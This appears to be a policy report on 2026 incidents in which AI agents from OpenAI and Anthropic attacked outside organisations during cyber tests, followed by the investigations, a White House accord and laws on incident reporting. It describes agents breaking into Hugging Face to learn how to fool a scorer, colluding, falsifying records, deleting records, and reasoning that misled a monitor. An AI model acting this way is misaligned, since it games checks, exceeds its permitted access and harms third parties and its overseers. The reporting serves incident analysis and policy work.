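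Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is fairly reassuring, but a model's written reasoning can mislead AI reviewers. When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on the old incidents, the monitors missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat its targets as simulated.

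The company also corrected its interpretation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they had no internet access and they appeared to believe that everything they found was part of the exercise. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

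The September account makes the incidents look worse than the July post did. The July post had stressed that the newest of the three models stopped once it identified its target as real, but when Anthropic reran that model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. The September account also states that Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records belonging to one of the organisations, which the July post had not mentioned.

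A quick but flawed account is better than silence if it is later corrected. But for about six weeks, other developers had a version that made the problem look easier to fix than it was.

Whether newer models have improved is also uncertain. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about why the newer ones did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware of being tested, in which case they may be no safer outside a test.

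### One contractor, four incidents

Irregular, a contractor, built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but Irregular's test environments were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed the mismatch between January and July.

Outside testers are supposed to catch what a developer misses, but each side can assume the other has checked. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security work earlier in the year had overlooked tests, especially those in outside environments. It had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

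A contractor that repeats a mistake can put every client that uses its tests at risk. It can also correct the mistake for all of them at once, so warning the contractor is important. Anthropic told Irregular four days after starting its search, and Irregular began its own investigation. Anthropic's July post does not say whether any of Irregular's other clients had the same problem.

### METR's investigations

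Both companies brought in METR, on quite different terms:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation | METR |
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices | Eight weeks, with the option to extend |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about 26 June to 13 July | The four incidents, with access to transcripts from other periods |
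| Access | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and conversations with nine researchers | A wide range of transcripts, and employees with permission to share confidential information |
| Findings | Published on 26 August | Apparently still unpublished in early December |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the results of the OpenAI investigation. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Only a few considered alerting OpenAI and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

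Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had said in July that its models did this to get the test solutions, but the agents already had a way to produce the answers. Test designers could not have removed the agents' main motive by hiding the answers more carefully.

The findings have unusual limits. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They saw no sign of deliberate deception in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed it. At least 96 of the transcripts also contained records that the agents had falsified, though the cases the investigators found were small and obvious.

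OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, apart from the general terms of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. METR and Redwood took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its model, and they used about $400,000 worth.

The investigation's narrow scope is a bigger problem. The investigators could not run the research model that drove the attack, and the agreement excluded questions about how the model's behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the company handled the incident. As a result, no one has published an independent explanation of why OpenAI did not act sooner.

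METR has broader access and more time for its Anthropic review. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended in early November, though either side may have proposed an extension. AISI also plans a review by METR and was still settling its scope in August. METR, a non-profit, would then be examining the failures of all three testers.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

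OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble about eight weeks before the company disclosed the problem publicly. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

In early July the agents' activity overwhelmed an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The leaders responsible for the repair did not know about the message exchange that colleagues had spotted in May.

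Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over Hugging Face user accounts and looked for flaws in the site as early as May. OpenAI's August report had already disclosed that agents used exposed Hugging Face accounts in May, and said there was no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion.

A more damaging report followed on 29 September. Months before the incident, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a New York Times article quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The Times had seen messages, but the claim that OpenAI added no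 security measures afterwards comes only from the employees, whom the newspaper did not name.

OpenAI had conceded part of this in August. Its technical report said some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary published the same day said they "should have". OpenAI also estimated that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company had such monitoring in 2026 but had not applied it to these tests.

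For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The change is sensible because it makes pausing the default. It would have helped on 27 June only if the system had rated that alert as severe.

### Calls for more detail

OpenAI's first announcement left out much of what other developers wanted to know. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, asked the company to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted a detailed transcript. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) also mentions a list of questions from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later became one of the three outside investigators.

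OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report once it completed its review, and did so five weeks after the first announcement. The report describes dates, mistakes and planned changes in detail but omits the exact instructions the agents received, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI did not respond to a question about this. Wijk and colleagues partly filled the gap by describing the instructions, which told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method.

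The essay *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the report contains almost none of the models' reasoning and none from OpenAI's employees. The first complaint is a little harsh, because OpenAI's accompanying summary quotes the models at length. The second is fair, because other companies could learn a lot from knowing why the on-call staff thought it safe to let the test continue.

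### Whether the models had reached "Critical"

Another dispute concerned OpenAI's risk tiers. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical tier for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets given only a general goal.

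The classification matters even for a model that OpenAI never intends to sell, because the company promises in its framework to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. Nolan (2026) reported this in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, four days after the first announcement.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the research model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, also thought a plain reading put the models in the top tier, but accepted that the wording left room for argument. For example, the flaws may not have covered "all severity levels".

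OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the tier, but later promised to review the incident with its internal safety bodies under the framework. On 7 August it confirmed that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, the tier below Critical. It also said that Astra, the upcoming model for which it could not rule out Critical, had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Neither that announcement nor the August summary gives a tier for the internal research model, which powered about 95% of the agents involved.

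The critics have a good case under the second definition. OpenAI concluded in its own technical report that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the framework's wording. Nobody had even given these agents the goal of attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the framework rates a single model, whereas hundreds of agents had pooled their discoveries. Wijk and colleagues do think the group reached milestones that one agent probably could not have reached alone. But an attacker could also run hundreds of copies, so a threshold that ignored this would understate the danger.

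OpenAI took some of the precautions that a Critical rating would call for. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and locked away its weights. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But without a Critical rating, OpenAI set the terms of the pause itself. By 18 August, it was rewriting the framework.

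### What the companies changed and what they kept to themselves

The disclosures led to new testing rules within weeks. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep tests off the internet by default, confirm that each task is solvable, tell the model what is off limits and monitor it in real time. AISI announced similar changes, and OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to its outside testers. Anthropic also used details that OpenAI had published to build new simulations for its own models. These changes did not require legislation, but each organisation wrote its own rules.

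The companies largely decided what the public would learn, whatever they had to tell regulators by law. Anthropic did not name the organisations its models had attacked, and OpenAI's technical report refers to one affected service only as "Organization 1". Withholding names may protect the victims, but it makes the accounts harder to check. Anthropic published one lightly redacted transcript and said in July that it could not yet release more without exposing those affected.

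METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models and analyse their training data, neither of which OpenAI's terms had allowed. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* suggested that legislators consider requiring companies to submit to such investigations after sufficiently serious incidents.

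Anthropic has promised to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria, which it will write itself, for what it reports and when.

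## The 2026 White House accord and the companies' planned standards body

On 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, President Trump and executives from six companies signed a new set of voluntary promises called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

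In one page, the companies promise four "layers" of protection for frontier models: internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board of directors. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

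### Who wrote it and who stayed out

The idea came from Zuckerberg, as Gold reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026). Zuckerberg had talked to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Stan reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026) that Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent round a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

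Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed, and their reasons are not public. Both companies had made the 2023 commitments and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. No Chinese or European developer signed. xAI did sign, though it was not among the 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments.

### What the four layers leave open

The internal controls must monitor models' capabilities and behavior "during training and deployment" in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Companies must also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Covering training is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which concerned public releases. An internal research model powered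 most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a promise about releases would not have applied to it.

The accord requires the controls to be "robust" but does not define the word. It does not specify what level of ability is dangerous or what a company must do when a model reaches that level. The companies' own safety frameworks are more exact. Monitoring is also of little use if nobody acts on it, as with the alert OpenAI's staff received two weeks before the break-in. Had the accord been in force, OpenAI would have broken its promise to ensure that models do not hack, but nobody would have known until the damage was done.

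The internal team must make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines the choices in setting up such a team. A company must decide whether the team examines individual models, wider systems or the company's governance. It must also decide whether to use its own staff, outsiders or both, how often they check, and how much sensitive information they see. The accord calls the team internal but doesn't otherwise specify any of this, or whom the team reports to. The reporting line may matter most, because a team that reports to the executive responsible for launching a model will be under pressure to find that the controls work.

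The outside auditor must assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. An auditor under the accord could therefore end up checking a company's controls against the company's own plans, whereas an accountant checks its books against accounting rules that it did not write. In that case, a weak filter would pass if it worked as designed.

The accord also lets a company use an "evaluator" instead of an auditor. Usually, an auditor checks whether a company followed its procedures, while an evaluator tests the model. Neither has a guaranteed right to see confidential information or publish the results. The accord requires the auditor or evaluator to be independent but doesn't define independence, and a company may choose and pay its own.

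The board committee receives reports from the auditor, the internal team and the staff who run the controls. With such a committee, the two OpenAI employees whose warnings executives did not act on might have reached directors who do not manage the company. However, the accord does not give the committee power to stop a release, and directors usually answer to shareholders, who may lose money if a launch is late.

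### The deadlines

The accord contained no dates. Trump gave the follow-up to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). But when it told companies to report incidents in October, it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

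On 3 December, after the task force met the six companies, the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives these deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap with dates for its technical controls |
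| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect, and try to convene independent directors for a compliance review |

The timetable makes the accord easier to check, but its deadlines are in an odd order. Companies must hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so the auditors may have nothing definite to check at first. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, when there may be little to review.

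There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline and still have no completed audit at the end of 2027. There is also no penalty for missing any of the dates.

The companies may also struggle to find auditors. Few organisations can do this work, and the White House announced the deadline for hiring one only four weeks ahead. Several companies may therefore choose the same auditor. That would make their results easier to compare, but any mistake the auditor made would affect all of them, much as one contractor's tests were behind all four of Anthropic's incidents.

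The companies promised to announce their roadmaps, so outsiders will be able to tell whether each company has published one. They may have to rely on a company's own account of whether it kept its other commitments.

### Compared with the 2023 promises

The accord is stronger than the July 2023 commitments on checking a company's controls, and much weaker on telling anyone what the checks find:

| | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
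|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Major public releases more powerful than the existing frontier | Frontier models during training and deployment |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming, with attention to five kinds of risk | Internal monitoring of abilities and alignment, with three example areas |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent experts help with red-teaming | An auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended |
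| Board oversight | None specified | An independent committee receives reports |
| Sharing | "Work toward" sharing with companies and governments, and join a forum | Regular meetings between the companies on standards and best practices |
| Public reporting | Publish safety evaluations and limitations of significant new models | None in the four layers |
| Future law | Commitments last until regulations cover substantially the same issues | It "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time |

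The four layers of the accord do not mention red-teaming. A company could comply by hiring an auditor to inspect its monitoring records, without anyone outside the company testing the model. The accord also omits bias and self-replication, which were among the five risks in 2023, and adds unauthorised hacking by the model itself.

The accord's weaker commitment to sharing is harder to defend. The 2023 promises were vague, but the White House at least named governments, civil society and academia as recipients. Under the accord's four layers, information goes up to the board and no further. The companies and the government lose little because they have built other channels since 2023, such as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement and the testing agreements with CAISI, but universities and the public have no comparable channel.

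Neither set of promises includes a penalty for companies that break it. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* noted this about the second group of signers in 2023. The Biden White House described its pledges as a first step towards binding obligations, but the Trump White House has been much less definite. Rugaber and colleagues reported that, hours before the signing, Trump promised the government would not support calls for "guardrails".

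### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are separately planning a standards body that could supply some of the missing definitions. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they wanted to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

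The idea goes back to a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. He wanted an American-led organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US brokerage firms.

According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese news report on the plan, SAFA would:

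- support third-party testing of models before release;
- write rules for reporting safety incidents;
- turn companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards;
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

The last two tasks would address the accord's main weakness, because an auditor could check a company against a common standard instead of the company's own intentions. But SAFA may not exist in time to decide which auditors are qualified for the first round, because the accord's signers have to choose them by 31 December.

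The working group has not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has enough resources. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that some members want to add tests to those CAISI runs, and that nobody has decided how the two bodies would divide the work. A second tester could cover more risks, but a company could then cite whichever result it preferred unless the two bodies agreed on what counted as a failure.

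SAFA would also decide which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, are not expected to be in the first round. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Their absence is awkward because nobody can withdraw an open model once people have copied it, so testing before release matters more than for a model that stays on a company's servers.

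### Who would pay for it and who would control it

Hassabis expected the funding to be substantial and to "likely mostly come from industry", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The money would pay for skilled staff and the computing power for large-scale tests. SAFA has no published budget.

An industry-funded regulator need not be weak. FINRA gets most of its money from the firms it oversees, but it works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can fine or expel firms. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. SAFA would have no such legal backing under the current plan, and its enforcement powers were still undefined in September, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A company that disliked a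 finding might leave SAFA and withdraw its funding.

The three companies had originally wanted federal oversight. Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 adds that Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on industry standards before the government got more involved. If this is right, Zuckerberg and Huang opposed a government-backed body and then went on to shape the much lighter accord.

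The government may still take part. In *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Daws (2026) reported in October that Clayton might let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. The companies do not need permission to write standards together, but official support could persuade others to join.

The choice of staff will affect SAFA's independence too. Candidates under discussion for senior posts include Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser whom the companies have reportedly approached about becoming chief executive, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, are possible scientific advisers. Some of those named may not have been approached. Barnes and Christiano know the subject very well, but Barnes runs an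 organisation that SAFA might have to certify, and Christiano has ties to a company it would oversee. SAFA would need clear rules on when advisers must stand aside.

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian competitor, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies writing them. His concern is reasonable, since a test that costs millions of dollars is a minor expense for Google but could keep a small company out of the market. Charging smaller developers less and giving them a vote on the standards would help, but exempting them would not make sense if their models were just as dangerous.

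李 also quotes someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and had a more basic worry that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to answer public concern without solving the problem. The three companies helped found the Forum partly to develop common safety standards, so they should at least explain why a second body would succeed where the first has not.

### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's own steps

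In a 3,800-word essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei urged companies to restrain the development of the most advanced systems so that researchers could better understand the threats, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He also called on companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had already been discussing such a body.

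Joint testing and a joint slowdown are separate proposals, but the first could make the second easier. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the two remaining duties to delay applies only if there is strong evidence that every relevant competitor can show its own models are safe enough. Anthropic currently has little way to get that evidence. If the same auditors applied the same tests to every leading developer, each company could see whether its rivals were being careful, and would have less reason to fear that its own caution would simply let them get ahead.

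Joint testing also carries less antitrust risk than a joint slowdown. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the three companies needed no antitrust waiver to work together on safety, and compared their work to cooperation among airlines.

Musk, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported Amodei's call to slow down. Huang called the warnings about AI "irresponsible", and Trump dismissed them as "hoaxes". Two weeks later, Amodei, Huang, Musk and Trump signed the accord. It includes auditing but no slowdown, which is probably why they could agree on it.

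Individual companies have gone further than the accord, which does not require any company to delay anything. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, and Altman said that pacing its progress sometimes meant "not training a model". Anthropic's pause of 30 November included a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model.

Anthropic had to give something up to take these measures, so they are better evidence of its intentions than a signature. But it acted without any assurance that its rivals would do the same. METR also needed more than six weeks for its first review of an Anthropic risk report, so a six-week delay may not leave enough time for a thorough outside check.

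### Whether the accord is enough

Trump and his advisers have treated the accord as an adequate response. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes him as treating the matter as settled. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and argued that it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models. His argument has some merit, but it is an odd defence of an accord that requires outside auditors. CAISI and METR have also shown that outsiders can find problems if a company gives them access.

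Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in making models safer.

Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord "a start", though they probably meant different things. Zuckerberg presented it as something the whole industry could agree on, and had reportedly opposed the plan for a body with government involvement. Amodei wants rules that bind every developer, and told reporters after the signing that how to address AI's "very real risks" was "still under discussion".

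Lehane said that OpenAI would also back bipartisan legislative proposals on catastrophic risks, including a framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, adding, "Whatever we can get through." House Speaker Johnson was less hopeful, saying that technological change had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

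Other critics object to relying on self-regulation at all. Bill Gates said in September that it was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised the idea that AI companies could police themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers could reduce the harm.

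"Only" is too strong, since voluntary tests have already led companies to fix dangerous flaws. But Pascal is right that the accord does nothing about who pays when a model causes damage. A company gets the profits from launching early, while other people may bear much of the cost of an accident. Making the company pay would give it a reason to be careful even when nobody is inspecting it.

Liability has limits, which is a good reason to have safety rules as well. A court can order OpenAI to compensate a business that its models hacked, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Lawsuits also usually come after the harm, and a near-miss may leave nobody with a claim.

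Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face intrusion under a California computer-fraud law, and that Anthropic warned investors about unpredictable legal claims. The accord could affect such cases even though it creates no legal duties. If an auditor tells a company that its controls are failing and the company does nothing, a plaintiff may be able to use the auditor's report against the company. That gives companies a reason to fix the problems auditors find, but also to limit what they ask auditors to examine.

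## Laws that turn testing and reporting into duties

The White House accord carries no penalties, but laws in California, New York and the European Union do. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for the most advanced general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to fine companies that breach them. Illinois has also enacted a law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's and New York's.

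All three laws leave developers to test their own models. They mainly turn practices that the leading companies had already adopted by choice into duties:

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers in two tiers, with most duties on large ones | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
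| Does the developer test itself? | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the Code usually expects outside evaluators as well |
| What it must publish | Safety framework; a report on each new model with summaries of risk assessments | Safety framework and other disclosures | A summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed to reduce risk |
| Incidents it must report | Catastrophic harm, some events that kill or injure, and some deception by a model | Safety incidents, under rules largely aligned with California's | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
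| To whom, and how fast | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | State authorities, 72 hours | AI Office, "without undue delay"; the Code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| Who may inspect | The law creates no inspector | The Department of Financial Services makes the rules and enforces them | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |
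| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For one violation, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would risk a penalty of up to $1 million in California, or 0.005% of its revenue, and up to $600 million in Europe, or 3%. California lawmakers cut their state's maximum from $10 million to $1 million while considering the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis.

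Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's bill or replace its whole text with that of California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, settled on a version that took much of California's wording but kept several of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the financial regulator's new rulemaking powers as broad, so some of the law's requirements will depend on the rules the regulator writes. The fines in the table are those Hochul's office announced when she signed the original bill.

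The EU's AI Act states companies' duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains in detail how a company can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The EU has postponed its rules for sensitive uses such as hiring, but not those for general-purpose models.

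### How a company's own policy becomes binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) builds on the safety frameworks that companies had already written. It credits the major developers with making such frameworks an industry best practice, but finds that not every developer reports consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, its use of outside assessors, its protection of model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty if the developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about how it is following the framework. A false or misleading statement is exempt if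 the developer made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

SB 53 makes it harder for a company to break a promise quietly, but the company still decides what its framework demands. It must describe its approach to using outside assessors, for example, but doesn't have to hire any. It can also change the framework, and so withdraw a promise, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law allows changes such as Anthropic's revision of its AI research threshold in July 2026, a week before the cutoff for its next risk assessment.

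New York likewise requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk's summary of the act.

Europe's Code also calls for a framework, in which companies define risk tiers in advance and decide which risks they will not accept. But Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires them to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that wrote a weak framework and followed it faithfully would have a good defence in California but could still be in breach in Europe, because the AI Office can ask whether its measures were adequate.

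The EU's rules give the public and outside researchers less information than California's law does, though. A company sends its full framework and model report to the EU's AI Office, while California requires it to publish its framework and summaries of its risk assessments on its website, with redactions where necessary. EU officials may therefore know much more than California officials do.

### The Hugging Face intrusion under each law

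OpenAI traced the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face to its own models on 20 July. Counting from that date, the three laws would have worked as follows:

| | In force at the time? | Was a report due? | Deadline if so | What OpenAI is known to have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | No, according to the state | 4 August | Told law enforcement and other authorities, which it did not name |
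| RAISE Act | No | No | 23 July, had it been in force | – |
| AI Act and Code | Yes, but the AI Office could not yet impose fines | Probably, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 July, under the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches | Notified EU authorities |

California's answer surprised many people. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", as the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. The reason lies in how SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm:

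- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law sets this at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

Nobody has reported that the intrusion injured anyone or came near to $1 billion in damage.

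The fourth category is harder to decide. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and it requires no injury. OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their own records and left each other messages, so their conduct arguably meets at least part of this definition.

SB 53 makes an exception for deception during a test designed to elicit it, but the exception applies only to the fourth category. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exception when it reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

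SB 53 would have required a report only if the deception also showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The state's view is defensible because the agents were trying to cheat on a test and did limited damage. But one could also argue that hundreds of agents attacking an outside company without permission showed an increased risk, even though no catastrophe followed. The law doesn't specify how to measure the increase, and OpenAI had little reason to adopt the stricter reading voluntarily.

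The Assembly analysis records that lawmakers narrowed an earlier draft so that some categories of incident cover only those that actually result in harm. That change excluded near-misses, which regulators could learn from before harm occurs.

The European position looks stronger, but partly by luck. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company has placed on the market and exclude models used only for research before then. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had become widely available on 9 July, two days before the attack. If the unreleased research model behind most of the agents had acted alone, the duty to report would have been much less clear.

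GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* confirms that OpenAI notified EU authorities and points out that the European rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident. SB 53 does not require one either. A regulator may therefore receive the company's account on time but have no other account to compare it with.

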